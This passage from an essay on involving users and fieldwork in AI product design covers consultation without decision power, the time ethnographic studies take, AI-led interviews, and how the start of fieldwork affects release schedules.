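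Deng and colleagues found that companies mostly consult users after the core features are final, which suggests that the criticism is often fair. But the criticism applies to consultation without power, and people can have power over some decisions and not others. At the Thai workshops, clinicians designed new working routines for their own clinics but had no say over the model, which Google controlled.

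A company could make the difference visible by stating, before the first meeting, which decisions participants can change, and by publishing afterwards what they changed. This would not stop it from offering only trivial decisions, but outsiders could see that it had done so. Participants should also be paid, since they do part of the company's design work.

### Fieldwork and release dates

Beede and colleagues spent eight months visiting clinics, whereas a product team may plan only two weeks to three months ahead. Some fieldwork is quicker. Elish spent 35 hours interviewing and observing for her first study at Duke, and the later team there interviewed 15 nurses and doctors within four months.

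Software can also speed up interviews, as Anthropic showed when it interviewed more than 80,000 people in a week. *Can AI interview?* (2026), which compares interviews led by AI with interviews led by people, explains that such tools could make it cheap enough to interview as many people as surveys usually do. The researchers used a small open model, so a university or a clinic could run something similar without sending the answers to an AI company. But an AI interviewer collects only what people think to type, so it cannot replace visiting a clinic and seeing that the lighting is dim.

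How much fieldwork delays a release also depends on when the fieldwork begins. Suppose a project will take a year and the fieldwork eight months. If both begin together, the researchers finish four months before the launch, and the builders can use early findings while data collection continues. If the fieldwork begins three months before the launch, the company has to delay the launch by five months or release the product without the full results.

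That reply is less helpful to a company that releases a new version of a chatbot every few months. Fieldwork on one version may be out of date before it is finished. The company would do better to study what changes more slowly, such as how a hospital divides work between nurses and doctors or what a school does when it suspects cheating. It could then use the findings for several versions.
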